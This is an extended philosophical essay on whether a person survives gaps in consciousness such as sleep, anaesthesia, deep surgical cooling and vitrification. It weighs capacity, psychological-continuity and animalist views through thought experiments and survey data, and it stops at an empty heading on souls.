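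In one hypothetical case, a surgeon mistakenly gives you an extra drug while you are under anaesthetic. The drug slightly alters the structures that produce consciousness, so that you could not wake even after the anaesthetic wore off. Your brain responds by releasing a chemical that completely reverses the changes. If survival requires an intact capacity at every moment, as Duncan says, the surgeon has killed you. Labukt doesn't think anyone could reasonably accuse the surgeon of killing you. It would also follow that the mistake was very lucky for someone else, who came into existence because of it and now has what used to be your brain. Dainton and Bayne find the same verdict on a similar case "highly implausible".

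They had introduced another kind of capacity in order to avoid this problem. A brain has a first-order capacity for consciousness if it would produce experience when triggered. It has a second-order capacity if it lacks the first-order one but would acquire it when left to itself under normal background conditions. A patient whose brain will mend itself has a second-order capacity throughout, so she survives the extra drug and any coma from which she would recover unaided.

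Labukt then supposes that the damage is the same but your brain can't repair it. The surgeon notices his mistake and quickly injects the chemical that reverses it. Until he does, you have neither a first-order nor a second-order capacity, so on Dainton and Bayne's remedy you die in this operation but not in the other. The only difference is whether the chemical came from your brain or from a syringe. Labukt thinks it would be better to say that you die in both operations than to draw the line there. His view is hard to reject, since a coma patient's family would be just as glad of a cure as of a natural recovery, and for the same reason.

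Dainton proposes, more generously, that a person in such a case has a defective capacity for consciousness if she can't have experiences but could gain the ability through fairly minor alterations, whoever makes them. This covers the syringe case, and presumably also the real comas that doctors reverse by treating the brain.

In the next operation, a surgeon removing your tonsils mistakenly aims his laser at the part of your brain responsible for consciousness, and damages it so badly that it is barely closer to producing consciousness than your liver is. The hospital has a scan of your brain and a machine that can rebuild it atom for atom. This is clearly not a minor alteration, so by Dainton's standard you cease to exist. Labukt thinks you would survive, although he is less sure than he was about the drugs.

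In the last operation, the surgeon decides that a demon has got into the mechanism that produces your consciousness. He removes the mechanism, dissolves it in a tank of acid, and then uses the machine to rebuild it down to the last particle. While the mechanism is dissolved, there is no capacity of any grade, so this case counts against every version that requires an unbroken capacity. Labukt finds the case disturbing, but the more he thinks about it, the less he can see how the operation would be bad for him. If his particles produce no experience for a few minutes anyway, he doesn't see the harm in their being apart for that time.

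If the patient survives the acid because the machine reuses her own particles, then survival depends on sameness of matter. Labukt considers a view on which people survive as long as the same matter produces their consciousness. But the brain replaces its molecules, and he thinks that most of the matter that produces a reader's present experience will have left her brain within a few months, so on this view nobody would survive for years. Suppose instead that a person survives if either the same matter or slowly replaced matter produces her consciousness. Aliens could then collect the matter as it leaves her, rebuild the old mechanism from it and put that in another body, and she would be two people. If the patient survives the acid because the machine restores the right arrangement, then she should also survive if it uses new particles. A replica could then be her, which Dainton, Duncan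 and McMahan all deny.

Labukt accepts that not everyone will share his reaction to the laser and the acid. Someone who says that the patient survives the syringe but not the acid has to draw a line between them, but the damage can increase gradually, with no obvious place to draw it. Dainton expects a wide range of borderline cases and counts this against his more generous proposal. Duncan admits that his own definition of stimulation is somewhat vague, but replies that almost every theory of survival has borderline cases. Being an animal, for example, is no more precise a condition. He is right, so vagueness alone is not a good reason to prefer a rival theory.

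### Ten seconds

The operations suggest that an unbroken capacity for consciousness isn't necessary for survival. Labukt uses other cases to test whether it is enough. In one, aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama, then destroy your body and all of your brain except the neurons responsible for your capacity for consciousness. They destroy the matching neurons in Obama's brain and put yours in their place. The man who wakes up a few hours later reminisces about being re-elected president.

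If survival consists in keeping the capacity for consciousness, that man is you. Labukt thinks that many people will doubt this, and that fewer would if your stream of consciousness had continued throughout the procedure and ended with Obama's memories of the election. But it would be surprising if adding an ordinary anaesthetic could make a survivable procedure fatal. Defenders of the view can argue that because you would clearly survive while awake, you would also survive while unconscious. Unger reasons in the opposite direction. He trusts people's judgments about unconscious patients more, because he thinks actual consciousness distracts them when they judge these cases.

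The same thing happens when the aliens replace the neurons themselves. If they destroy your consciousness-producing mechanism and then install a perfect copy, you do not survive on any of these versions. Duncan requires the two mechanisms to have parts in common, which they do not, and Dainton denies that their experiences could be co-conscious. Replacing one neuron is harmless, because nearly everything remains. But suppose the aliens replace every neuron in the mechanism, one by one, in ten seconds.

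If they do this while you are under an anaesthetic, Labukt finds it worrying, because it seems much too similar to removing the mechanism and putting in the copy ten seconds later. The only difference is that the new neurons are briefly next to old ones, and he can't believe that this decides whether you survive. But if you are awake, eating chocolate, and the taste continues unchanged for the whole ten seconds, he is strongly tempted to say that you continue with it. He adds that such a replacement could be happening to you as you read, and asks whether that would really mean that you will be gone in a few seconds.

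Duncan and Dainton set no speed limit on gradual replacement, so they have to say that you survive it under the anaesthetic too. McMahan does set a limit, so he has to say that the replacement destroys you even while you are enjoying the chocolate. This also conflicts with Duncan's direct argument, because you could be certain throughout that you were the one tasting it. Accepting both reactions, so that you survive if awake and die if unconscious, would imply that dozing off halfway through the procedure kills you.

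Dainton defends his verdict by comparing a brain to an electric railway. The rail that carries the power can have an electrical potential along its whole length, whether it is one long piece or several short pieces laid end to end. Similarly, he says, a subject survives as long as the potential for fully continuous consciousness is uninterrupted, whether or not the new neurons bring new capacities with them. The comparison clarifies his view, but it won't persuade someone who shares Labukt's worry that a person's survival must consist in more than an unused potential passing quickly from one set of neurons to another.

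### Strict capacities and loose ones

Together, these cases pose a dilemma for the view. If survival requires an intact capacity for consciousness at all times, some ordinary comas are fatal. If a defective capacity counts, the coma patient survives, but it becomes less believable that keeping such a capacity is enough. In the Obama case, the aliens could then destroy your neurons until what remains barely qualifies as a defective capacity, and repair it with neurons from Obama's brain. The view would imply that the person who wakes is still you, even though very little of you is left and, for part of the procedure, no stream of consciousness could have run through what remained, even in principle. The ten-second replacement also becomes a more serious problem, since the aliens could now be replacing the neurons of a mechanism that doesn't work.

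McMahan's word "irreversibly" seems to imply that a coma patient who will recover never stopped existing, since only an irreversible loss of the capacity ends a person. But whether a loss is reversible depends on the equipment available. A hospital with Labukt's machine could reverse even the damage done by the acid, while a poorer hospital might be unable to reverse the damage that the syringe repairs. It is odd for a patient's existence to depend on the hospital's equipment. If it depends instead on what any possible technology could do, hardly anyone whose particles still exist has irreversibly lost the capacity.

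Labukt considers two replies that committed defenders might give, and dismisses neither. The first is that the case for tying survival to consciousness is strong enough to justify accepting some odd consequences. Duncan is best placed to give this reply, because he thinks his argument gives certainty about what happens while a person is awake. The second is that the alternatives are no better. Labukt grants that every theory of personal identity tends to run into trouble when philosophers ask exactly which continuity matters and whether a person could ever survive without it. A simple soul, which has no parts to replace or dismantle, would avoid most of the problems his cases raise, but few defenders of the capacity view want to rely on one.

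That reply is a fair defence against someone who wants to abandon the whole approach, but it doesn't help in choosing between its versions. For that choice, real cases should count for more than imaginary ones. Doctors do reverse comas, and everyone who deals with the patients afterwards treats them as the same people. The Obama case is imaginary, and people's reactions to it are uncertain and divided. Dainton's looser standard does badly on that case, while Duncan's strict one does badly on patients who may be in hospital now, so if one has to be rejected, there is a stronger case for rejecting Duncan's.

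### The cooled patient

Whether a patient whose brain doctors have cooled to 20 °C keeps her capacity for consciousness depends on what counts as a trigger. An alarm clock won't wake her, and nothing can produce experience in her brain until someone warms it and restores its blood supply. She keeps the capacity if those steps count as triggers; otherwise, she loses it and the surgeons give her a new one. A comparison with a damp match supports the first answer, because drying the match lets it light without giving it a new head. Drying would not help a match whose head had washed away.

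On Duncan's definition, the cooled brain is like the damp match. Warming it and restarting the circulation neither adds nor removes the parts responsible for consciousness, nor need it rearrange them, and he already counts resuscitation as stimulation. On this view a flat EEG is not a threat to the patient's existence, but damage to her brain could be. Applied to the four conditions, the different versions give these verdicts:

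| What has to last | Dreamless sleep | General anaesthesia | Flat EEG in deep cooling | Vitrified brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intact capacity (Duncan) | Survives | Survives | Survives if the structures that produce consciousness stay intact | Survives only if rewarming would restart it without repairs |
| A first- or second-order capacity (Dainton and Bayne) | Survives | Survives | Survives, even if her brain has to heal itself afterwards | Ends if someone else would have to repair it |
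| At least a defective capacity (Dainton) | Survives | Survives | Survives, even if doctors have to make minor repairs | Depends on whether the repairs would be minor |
| The original brain tissue, with its capacity (McMahan) | Survives | Survives | Survives if the tissue can still support consciousness | Depends on whether the same tissue could work again |

Defenders of this view can distinguish a sleeper from a brain that has suffered some greater loss, which defenders of unbroken experience could not do. They draw the line at the loss of structure rather than the loss of activity. A vitrified brain may have kept all the structure that matters or lost some of it, and until someone revives one, it is hard to know how much repair it would need.

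Gottlieb accepts that subjects survive in this way but denies that this gives them what they want from survival. He imagines that John dies and that a being wakes in the afterlife whose consciousness continues John's. It has none of John's memories, beliefs or intentions and can't form new ones. It sees, hears and tastes, but it can't think about or report its experiences. Gottlieb agrees that this being is John but denies that the continuity of consciousness alone gives John a reason for egoistic concern about it. If John learned that the being would be in agony for a year, he would surely be afraid, and that is the reaction Dainton and Bayne rely on. But if he learned that it would spend the year tasting chocolate, he might reasonably feel that he had lost nearly everything he had hoped to wake up to.

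## The view that a mind survives through its memory and character

The being that wakes in Gottlieb's afterlife has John's consciousness but none of his memories or plans, so defenders of psychological continuity would say it isn't John. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century accept some version of the psychological continuity view. The entry includes Dainton among them, although he thinks the only mental feature that has to last is the capacity for consciousness.

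### Locke and the brave officer

The view comes from a chapter on identity that Locke added to his *Essay* in 1694. He distinguished the man, who is a living animal, from the person, who is a thinking being that can consider itself the same at different times and places. He held that a person's existence extends as far back as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. In his example, if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought all the prince's thoughts with it, the result would be the same man as the cobbler but the same person as the prince.

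Locke himself wrote that forgetfulness constantly interrupts consciousness, and that in sound sleep people have no thoughts, or none of the waking kind. Someone might therefore doubt whether the same substance thinks on Monday and on Tuesday. Locke thought this doubt had no bearing on whether the person is the same. If Tuesday's consciousness includes Monday's actions, the same person exists on both days, just as a man who changes his clothes "with a long or a short sleep between" is still one man.

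Some early critics objected that Locke's principles implied people would "awake with new souls each morning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes the philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn's 1702 reply. Like Locke, she compared thinking with motion, arguing that a soul that starts thinking again is no more a new soul than a body that starts moving again is a new body. Locke could also have accepted that people wake with new souls, since he held that one person can pass from soul to soul.

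Thomas Reid raised a more damaging objection in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the boy is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the general, so the boy is the general. But the general doesn't remember the boy's experience, so by the same rule he isn't the boy.

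Sedatives often leave a patient with no memory of the minutes before an operation. She may talk with the anaesthetist and later remember none of it. Read literally, Locke's rule implies that she is not the person who had that conversation.

The Locke scholar Margaret Atherton reads Locke less literally. She takes his "consciousness" to be a single centre of awareness that persists in the way an animal's life does, whatever it remembers. That reading avoids Reid's objection, but it needs an account of what sustains the centre during dreamless sleep.

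Later defenders of this view still relied on memory but no longer required it to be direct. The general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy, so an overlapping chain of memories connects the general to the boy.

Joseph Butler had made a different objection in 1736, that consciousness of being the same person presupposes being the same person, so it can't be what makes someone the same person. If people can remember only their own experiences, one has to know whose experience it was before counting a memory as genuine. Defenders answer with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience need not have been one's own. Reid argued in *Memory* that his memory of a conversation twenty years earlier was excellent evidence that he had taken part in it, but that he would have taken part in it even if he had forgotten. The chain partly answers this,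 because it allows a person to have done things she can no longer recall.

### Beliefs that last through the night

On this view, the patient survives the operation because the woman who wakes remembers the ward and the drive to the hospital, and those memories link her to the woman who arrived. The bridge problem doesn't arise, because the view doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness.

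The memory view has trouble with periods of unconsciousness. Someone in dreamless sleep is recalling nothing, and she will never recall an experience from that time because she isn't having one, so no memory links her, as she is then, to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on the memory view, you have never existed while unconscious, and the person asleep in your bed last night was someone else.

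The patient would likewise stop existing when the anaesthetic took effect and start existing again in the recovery room. This is hard to reconcile with Locke's own principle that one thing can't have two beginnings of existence. Reid thought this impossible, because a thing that stopped existing and then started again would have existed before it was produced.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker offered a better account, which replaces memory with causal dependence in general. It has two parts:

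- A later being is *psychologically connected* with an earlier one if she is in her present mental states largely because of the mental states the earlier one was in.
- She is *psychologically continuous* with the earlier one if a chain of such connections joins them.

People aren't attending to most of their mental states at any given moment. A woman who believes that her sister lives in Leeds may think about it for only a minute a day, but she believes it all day and while she sleeps. She has the belief at seven in the morning because she had it at three. Her intention to repaint the kitchen and her dislike of dogs last through the night in the same way. Philosophers call these standing states. They don't need any experience to keep them in existence, so this view can easily explain how a person survives a gap in experience. A sleeper has thousands of standing states, so on this view she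 still exists while she sleeps.

Whether the cooled patient still has her standing beliefs depends on how the brain holds them. Laboratory work on stored memory tries to show that they are patterns of connections between neurons. If they are, they can outlast the activity that formed them. If they instead need constant firing, cooling would erase them and she would wake without them. Those who think a mind survives through its memory and character therefore have reason to care about a flat EEG only if it indicates a loss of memory or character.

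### Which causes count

Shoemaker's definition depends on the word "because", which could cover many kinds of cause. Suppose a machine copies all the mental contents of your brain into a stranger's brain, replacing what was there, and erases yours. The man with the stranger's brain now remembers your childhood and intends to keep your appointments because you did. Shoemaker thinks this man is you, but Unger disagrees because he thinks a person's own brain has to carry her mind.

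A defender of Shoemaker's view could argue that the brain matters only because it reliably preserves memory and character. A deaf woman with a cochlear implant hears the doorbell, even though the sound reaches her auditory nerve by an unusual route, because that route reliably gives her the right experience. Similarly, if a machine preserved memory and character just as reliably as brain tissue does, it is hard to see why the tissue should matter.

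The case for Unger's view is that an exact copy sometimes can't replace the original. A woman who loses her grandmother's letters in a fire has lost them, even if she has good photographs of every page. But a novelist who burns her manuscript after photocopying it still has her novel. The two philosophers disagree about whether a person is more like the letters, which are particular objects, or the novel, which can exist in many copies, and these examples don't settle the question.

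In *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022), a machine records the exact state of your body and sends the information to Titan, a moon of Saturn, where a second machine builds an identical body and brain out of new matter. The paper argues that this doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, so if you survive ordinary life, you survive the trip. A reader who is sure that the person on Titan is someone else can use the same argument to conclude that nobody survives ordinary life either. The paper allows for something close to that, since it suggests that people may have little self-interested reason to care about survival.

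### When the information is gone

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle took the reliable-cause version close to its limit. In the 1990s he defended cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them. He proposed that a person is dead only when the structures that encode her memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover them, even in principle. He called this the information-theoretic criterion of death.

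By this standard, neither a stopped heart nor a flat EEG makes someone dead. Even severe brain damage doesn't, if enough remains to work out how the brain was before. The text of a torn-up letter still exists while someone has the pieces, but not after someone burns them and stirs the ash. Merkle, a cryptographer, compared reconstructing a damaged brain to breaking a code.

On this view, whether a vitrified brain's mind can survive depends on whether the brain's arrangement can still be read, not on how much repair it would need. Cracks from the cooling, or poisoning by the chemicals that keep ice from forming, might leave that information in the brain even if the damage needed far more repair than Dainton would call minor. The patient whose surgeon dissolves part of her brain in acid would also survive, because the hospital kept a scan.

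Merkle's criterion also seems to avoid tying a patient's existence to the equipment in her hospital, but it still depends on a guess about the limits of technology. Most physicists think that the basic laws of nature never destroy information, so an unlimited intelligence could reconstruct a cremated brain from the smoke, ash and escaping heat. If that counted as recovery "in principle", nobody would ever have died. Merkle must therefore mean recovery by some means that people could actually build one day.

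Another problem is that if the information is all that matters, it doesn't have to stay in a brain. On this view, a woman who stores a complete recording of her brain and is then fatally injured in a car crash would not be dead. Some people who hope for this kind of survival would agree. But a technician could use the recording more than once, creating several people with her memory and character.

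### Two successors from one recording

Bernard Williams objected to this view in the 1950s. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes one day with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, and historians find that they fit the records perfectly. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert on the same morning. If the memories made Charles Fawkes, they would make Robert Fawkes too. But Charles and Robert are two men and Fawkes was one, so they can't both be him, and neither has a better claim than the other. Williams concluded that neither would be Fawkes. He thought that even if nothing had happened to Robert, Charles would only be a man uncannily like Fawkes.

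Recordings make the objection sharper. Let $O$ be the patient before the operation, and let $A$ and $B$ be two women whom technicians build from the same recording of her brain. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, then

$$O = A \quad \text{and} \quad O = B, \quad \text{so} \quad A = B.$$

Suppose two women, $A$ and $B$, both have the memory and character of an earlier woman, $O$. If psychological continuity were enough for survival, both would be $O$, and so $A$ and $B$ would be the same woman. But $A$ can go home while $B$ stays in the ward, so they are two women, and psychological continuity alone is not enough. It is disputed whether this also shows that $A$ isn't $O$ when $A$ is the only successor. It seems that whether $A$ is $O$ should depend only on $O$, $A$ and how they are related, and not on whether a technician also makes $B$. If that is right, then $A$ isn't $O$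 even when nobody makes $B$. The same puzzle arises if surgeons divide one brain between two bodies, a case that Derek Parfit used to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival.

Reid held that nobody in his right mind doubts his own identity as far back as he clearly remembers, but duplicates would have good reason to doubt theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another, causing a moment's unconsciousness. Two people wake with the same memories of stepping in, but only one of them did, and neither can tell whether he is the one.

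Many defenders of psychological continuity, including Shoemaker, reply by adding a no-branching rule. A later person is you only if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is at that time. You therefore survive if you have one such successor but cease to exist if you have two. The rule restores consistency, but it has the strange result that a second successor ends your existence without injuring you.

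If a copy made from a recording counts as a successor, the no-branching rule implies that making a perfect copy of your brain state would end your life, even if the process never touched you. Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, imagines a travel agent who offers a week in Tahiti for \$10,000. For \$6,000, an exact copy of you will go instead while you lie under an anaesthetic. Someone who thinks the copy would be her might take the discount, but someone who accepts the no-branching rule and counts the copy as a successor should refuse, because neither the copy nor the person under the anaesthetic would be her.

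The rule also runs into difficulty when the copies are made at different times. Suppose technicians make $A$ in March and make $B$ from the same recording ten years later. If a rival ends a person whenever it appears, $A$ lives as the patient for ten years and then stops being her, or stops existing, because of an event $A$ may never hear of. If a later rival means that $A$ was never the patient, nobody could know in March whether she had survived. If being first is enough, which copy is the patient could depend on which of two machines finishes a second sooner. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that the earlier versions of the rule are all inadequate and proposes a new one, which suggests that the rule isn't an obvious part of what people mean by survival.

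The American philosopher Robert Nozick published a subtler proposal in 1981. On his view, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier one's "closest continuer", meaning that it grows out of the earlier one closely enough and nothing else does so more closely. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose three members end up in Istanbul and keep meeting there, believing all the others are dead. If they are right, they are the Vienna Circle, but if nine others have been meeting in America the whole time, the three are only an offshoot.

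Applied to people, this view implies that copying you without harming you does not kill you. You keep your own brain as well as your memories, so you are your own closest continuer and the copy is a new person. If an accident destroys your brain and one copy remains, the copy may be you if it is close enough. If two copies remain and are equally close, neither is you.

Nozick accepts that a person's survival can depend on what becomes of others, and his example of the Vienna Circle makes that look natural. Reid had already given a reason to distrust such examples. People say that an old regiment fought in a battle a century ago, although none of its present members were alive then. Reid thought that this kind of identity is a convenience of speech, and that where to draw its limits is often a question about words. He held that the identity of a person is never like that. Anyone who agrees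 with him will think that Nozick's closest continuer theory works for clubs and regiments but not for people.

Others accept both branches. David Lewis defended the proposal that two people were in the patient's bed all along. They shared the earlier part of their lives, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and the technician only separated them. This avoids contradiction because $A$ and $B$ were never one person, but it makes the number of patients in the bed on Monday depend on what somebody does with a recording on Friday.

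Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, defends what writers on mind uploading call branching identity. Uploading means recreating a person's mind in a computer or another artificial system. Wiley places identity in a person's present memory of herself as someone with a coherent identity, not in anything that runs through time. If a person has several successors, each has that memory, so he sees no ground for calling one of them the survivor and the others mere copies.

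Wiley's view is a fair account of how to treat the two women, and it would be cruel to tell either that she is a fake. But it fails as an account of numerical identity, because after a week apart $A$ and $B$ are plainly two people, and one patient can't be both. Wiley needs either something like Lewis's idea that two people can share a beginning or a looser relation than identity, in which case "she survives" means that someone suitably related to her survives.

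Knight hopes to remove the problem by showing that conscious states can't be duplicated. But he defines a conscious state as including whose state it is, so even if his argument from relativity succeeds, it doesn't rule out a machine building someone who is exactly like the patient but isn't her. Williams thought Charles was a replica of this kind.

### A brain restarted in place

None of this counts against the survival of a patient who wakes from deep cooling. She has one brain, which nobody can restart twice at the same time, so she is the only person psychologically continuous with the woman who was cooled. She therefore satisfies the no-branching rule and is the closest continuer. Her memories also reached her in the normal way, through the same tissue, as Unger requires.

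Wiley's analysis of uploading shows that her case has little in common with the troublesome ones. He distinguishes breaks in place, matter, time and function. The table shows which of these occur in each of four cases, combining time and function as a pause in activity. It also gives the verdict on each case from both sides of the debate over which causes count.

| Case | New place and new matter? | Does activity pause? | If her own brain must carry her memory | If any reliable cause will do |
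|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cooling and rewarming | No | Yes | She survives | She survives |
| Vitrified brain, revived in place | No | Yes | She survives if the tissue kept her memory and character | She survives if the information is recoverable |
| Instant teletransportation | Yes | No | She does not survive | She survives, if she has no rival successor |
| Slicing a preserved brain, scanning it and building a copy | Yes | Yes | She does not survive | She survives, if she has no rival successor |

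On this view, a pause in brain activity never affects whether a mind survives. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether a change of matter does, with one side treating it as decisive and the other as irrelevant.

The patient avoids branching only in practice, since someone could in theory scan her brain while it was cold and build a second woman from the scan. Anyone who held the no-branching rule and accepted any reliable cause would then have to say that the patient died in surgery, although the surgeons did everything right. Nozick would say that she lived. So would anyone who requires the same brain, and this looks like a good reason to require it. The situation can't arise with the methods Wiley describes, because the scan involves cutting the preserved brain into slices, so its custodians can't both scan it and keep it for revival.

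### How philosophers divide

In autumn 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited (23%) completed the PhilPapers survey, an online poll of academic philosophers. On personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view, and 14.9% the "further-fact" view that identity is something beyond psychological and biological continuity. Respondents could endorse more than one answer or give a different one, as 26.6% did.

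| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, with a digital emulation in place of the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Only about a thousand people answered the question on uploading, and many of them had volunteered for extra questions. Results for those required to answer it were within about two percentage points of results for the others, so the volunteers didn't distort the overall result much.

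Of the 1,785 respondents, 705 favoured a psychological view of identity, but only 555 thought that people survive the teletransporter. At least 150 philosophers therefore hold a psychological view without saying that a perfect psychological successor at the destination would be the traveller. We would expect this if many of them agree with Unger about causes, or if some have doubts about branching.

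*Who Are You?*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, reported the corresponding figures from the 2009 survey, in which 36.1% favored survival and 31.1% favored death. The difference between the two surveys doesn't show that philosophers have become less likely to think a person survives teletransportation, because the 2009 survey covered 99 selected departments, the 2020 one reached a much broader group, and the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question.

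*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* mentions two lessons someone might draw from this sort of disagreement. One is that imaginary cases are a poor way to find out what people think about survival. The other is that there is no fact about personal identity for their judgments to track. The even split over the teletransporter is consistent with either, but it could also mean that the question is hard and about half of the people with a firm answer have got it wrong.

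The survey had no questions about sleep, anaesthesia or cooling. Its teletransporter question involves new matter and its uploading question involves a new kind of machinery, but neither mentions a pause in brain activity. A philosopher could answer "death" to both and still expect to survive deep hypothermic surgery.

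## The view that a mind survives with its living body or its soul

Fewer philosophers in the survey chose the biological view or the further-fact view than the psychological view, but the first two explain more simply why a patient can expect to wake from surgery. On the biological view, she is a living animal. On the best-known version of the further-fact view, she is an immaterial soul, or has one as her essential part. Either way, she can stop being conscious without ceasing to exist.

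### Human animals

Animalism is the view that each human person is a certain living organism. For Madden, the basic reason to believe it is that an animal goes wherever the patient goes. Madden thinks that critics have to show why anyone should treat a person and her animal as two things, since nobody starts with separate ideas of them. Astronomers, by contrast, had separate ideas of the Morning Star and the Evening Star before they discovered that the two were one object.

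The philosopher Eric Olson argues that the patient is an animal. There is an animal in her bed with a working brain, and it would be odd to deny that it thinks. If she is something else, two beings in the bed are having the same thoughts, and she can't tell which one she is. Some opponents reply that the two share a single set of experiences, just as a statue and its clay together weigh no more than the statue alone. This makes it less strange that there are two thinkers, but it doesn't explain how the patient could know which one she is. The comparison doesn't help with that problem, because a statue never has to work out whether it is the clay.

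Animalists can easily explain survival through sleep or anaesthesia. When a vet anaesthetises a dog, the same dog wakes up, because its heart kept beating and its cells kept using oxygen. They can also say that the patient survives in Labukt's case of the surgeon with the tank of acid, because the animal on the table stays alive throughout. Cases in which the processes of life stop are harder for them.

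### Van Inwagen's frozen cat

Peter van Inwagen discusses such a case in *Material Beings* (1990). He argues that particles make up a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are no tables or stones, only particles arranged like tables and stones. Nolan's *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings* calls the book immensely important, although hardly any metaphysicians accept this conclusion. *Can Life Be a Criterion of Persistence Through Time?* (Conni, 2004) explains that a life maintains itself, as a flame or a wave does, but that it is much clearer with a life whether we have observed the same one on two occasions. In van Inwagen's view, an organism lasts as long as its life does, whatever particles pass through it.

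Suppose somebody freezes a healthy cat and later revives it. The revived cat is surely the one that went into the freezer. But if its life stopped while it was frozen, van Inwagen's theory seems to imply that the freezer contained no cat during that time.

Van Inwagen distinguishes a life that is suspended from one that is disrupted. According to Conni, a cat's life is not disrupted as long as its atoms stay bonded together, so freezing the cat only suspends its life, and the same life continues after thawing. Scattering the atoms would disrupt the life, and the cat would cease to exist. Van Inwagen applies this to people too. Zimmerman, in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, quotes his view that nobody could reconstitute a totally destroyed man, because the destruction breaks the causal chain between the man and any later copy.

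Van Inwagen is inclined to say that the frozen cat is still alive, since its particles are still interacting. According to Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, he calls such an animal a "living corpse". For readers who disagree, he offers a revised rule, on which particles make up an organism if their activity "constitutes or results from a life". The added words, "or results from", cover particles that have stopped changing, provided their activity constituted a life when they last changed. A frozen cat meets this condition, but a cat that died last week doesn't, because its particles have kept changing through decay.

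Skowronski points out that a frozen corpse would show the same small-scale activity as the frozen cat, so that activity can't be what makes the cat alive. The revised rule also has trouble with duplicates. Suppose a scientist prints Elsa, an exact copy of a frozen cat called Anna. Elsa's particles have never taken part in a life, so the rule implies that Anna is a cat and Elsa is only a collection of particles, although nobody could find any physical difference between them. Skowronski proposes that particles make up an organism if, as arranged, they are disposed to engage in a life. Elsa then counts as a cat too, though she isn't Anna.

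This proposal closely resembles the capacity view, but it concerns life instead of consciousness. It has the same difficulty in saying how much help a body can need before it no longer has the disposition.

Gilmore, in *When do things die?*, suggests where to draw the line between a stopped organism and a dead one. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals usually less than half a millimetre long, can dry out and remain viable for years. In the early 1950s Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero and revived them after about two hours. Gilmore argues that a tardigrade in this state isn't alive, because it isn't metabolising, and isn't dead, because it is intact and needs only warmth and water to resume living. It may have some damage, but it can restart before the damage is repaired.

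A frozen organism can therefore exist without being alive. Gilmore notes that the philosophers Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz think instead that it stops existing when its life stops and exists again if it revives.

Gilmore also distinguishes an animal's condition from its prospects. He imagines a dried tardigrade riding through deep space on a rock when all the stars around it explode. From that moment nothing can save it, but it seems wrong to say it dies before the radiation arrives. *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death* objects to defining death by what technology can reverse, an objection that McMahan's criterion also faced.

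### The patient in the cold

Deep surgical cooling is less drastic than freezing a cat. At 20 °C the patient's cells still use energy slowly, so surgeons have only a limited time before lack of oxygen harms her. Her heartbeat and breathing have stopped, but an animalist can say that her life has merely slowed.

Deep cooling can also stop activity in the brainstem, which regulates breathing and heartbeat, so a version of animalism that made life depend on the brainstem would have more trouble. Belshaw rejects that version on general grounds in *Animals, Identity and Persistence*, arguing that a working brainstem is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal's life to continue.

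Van Inwagen's distinction matters more for vitrification, which stops the body's chemistry. If doctors vitrified a healthy patient, her particles would go directly from taking part in a life to being still, and van Inwagen's rule would count her life as suspended. But cryonics teams begin only after a patient is legally dead, and her cells may deteriorate before the cold stops the decay. Whether her particles were still engaged in a life when they last changed depends on whether that life ended with her heartbeat or continued for a while in her tissues. Gilmore's test also requires that she be able to restart without prior repair, and nobody knows how to restart a vitrified human body.

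### Going with the cerebrum

The main objection to animalism concerns transplants, not gaps in brain activity. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, working and undamaged, into a body whose own cerebrum has recently been destroyed. The person who now has it answers to your name, remembers your childhood and knows your passwords. Your original body goes on breathing without any experience. Madden reports that most people who encounter this case think you would go with the cerebrum. But no animal seems to have moved, because one animal has lost an organ and another has gained one. If you moved and no animal did, you aren't an animal. Duncan's argument from a single thought supports the same conclusion.

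Olson accepts that you would stay behind. As Gottlieb explains, Olson thinks that relations of practical concern, such as egoistic concern and moral responsibility, are closely connected with psychological continuity and usually, but not always, accompany identity. So you would have reason to care about the person with your cerebrum much as you now care about yourself, which could explain why people mistake that person for you.

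This reply is consistent, but it makes the animalist's assurance of survival less valuable to the patient. If her concern for the future should follow her memory and character, she can learn that the animal will survive the operation and still not know what she most wants to know. Unger argues that no biological conception of people fits their concern for their own futures or their moral thinking, and he considers this an overwhelming case for a psychological view. His argument assumes that what a person is must match what she has reason to care about. Olson denies this, so the objection is decisive only for those who already accept the assumption.

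Madden's *Human Persistence* defends animalism in the opposite way. It argues that an animal could go with its transplanted cerebrum, and that philosophers have overlooked this because they misunderstand what organisms are. Animals can survive losing a great deal of their bodies, and an animal's psychology may be as much a part of its biology as its digestion. But the breathing body left behind also seems to be an animal with a claim to be the original. Madden acknowledges that critics find this version unprincipled because it has to choose the best candidate, as Nozick's theory does. This version also has to say how much a cerebrum counts when it isn't working, which makes animalism's account of gaps less simple.

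### Souls

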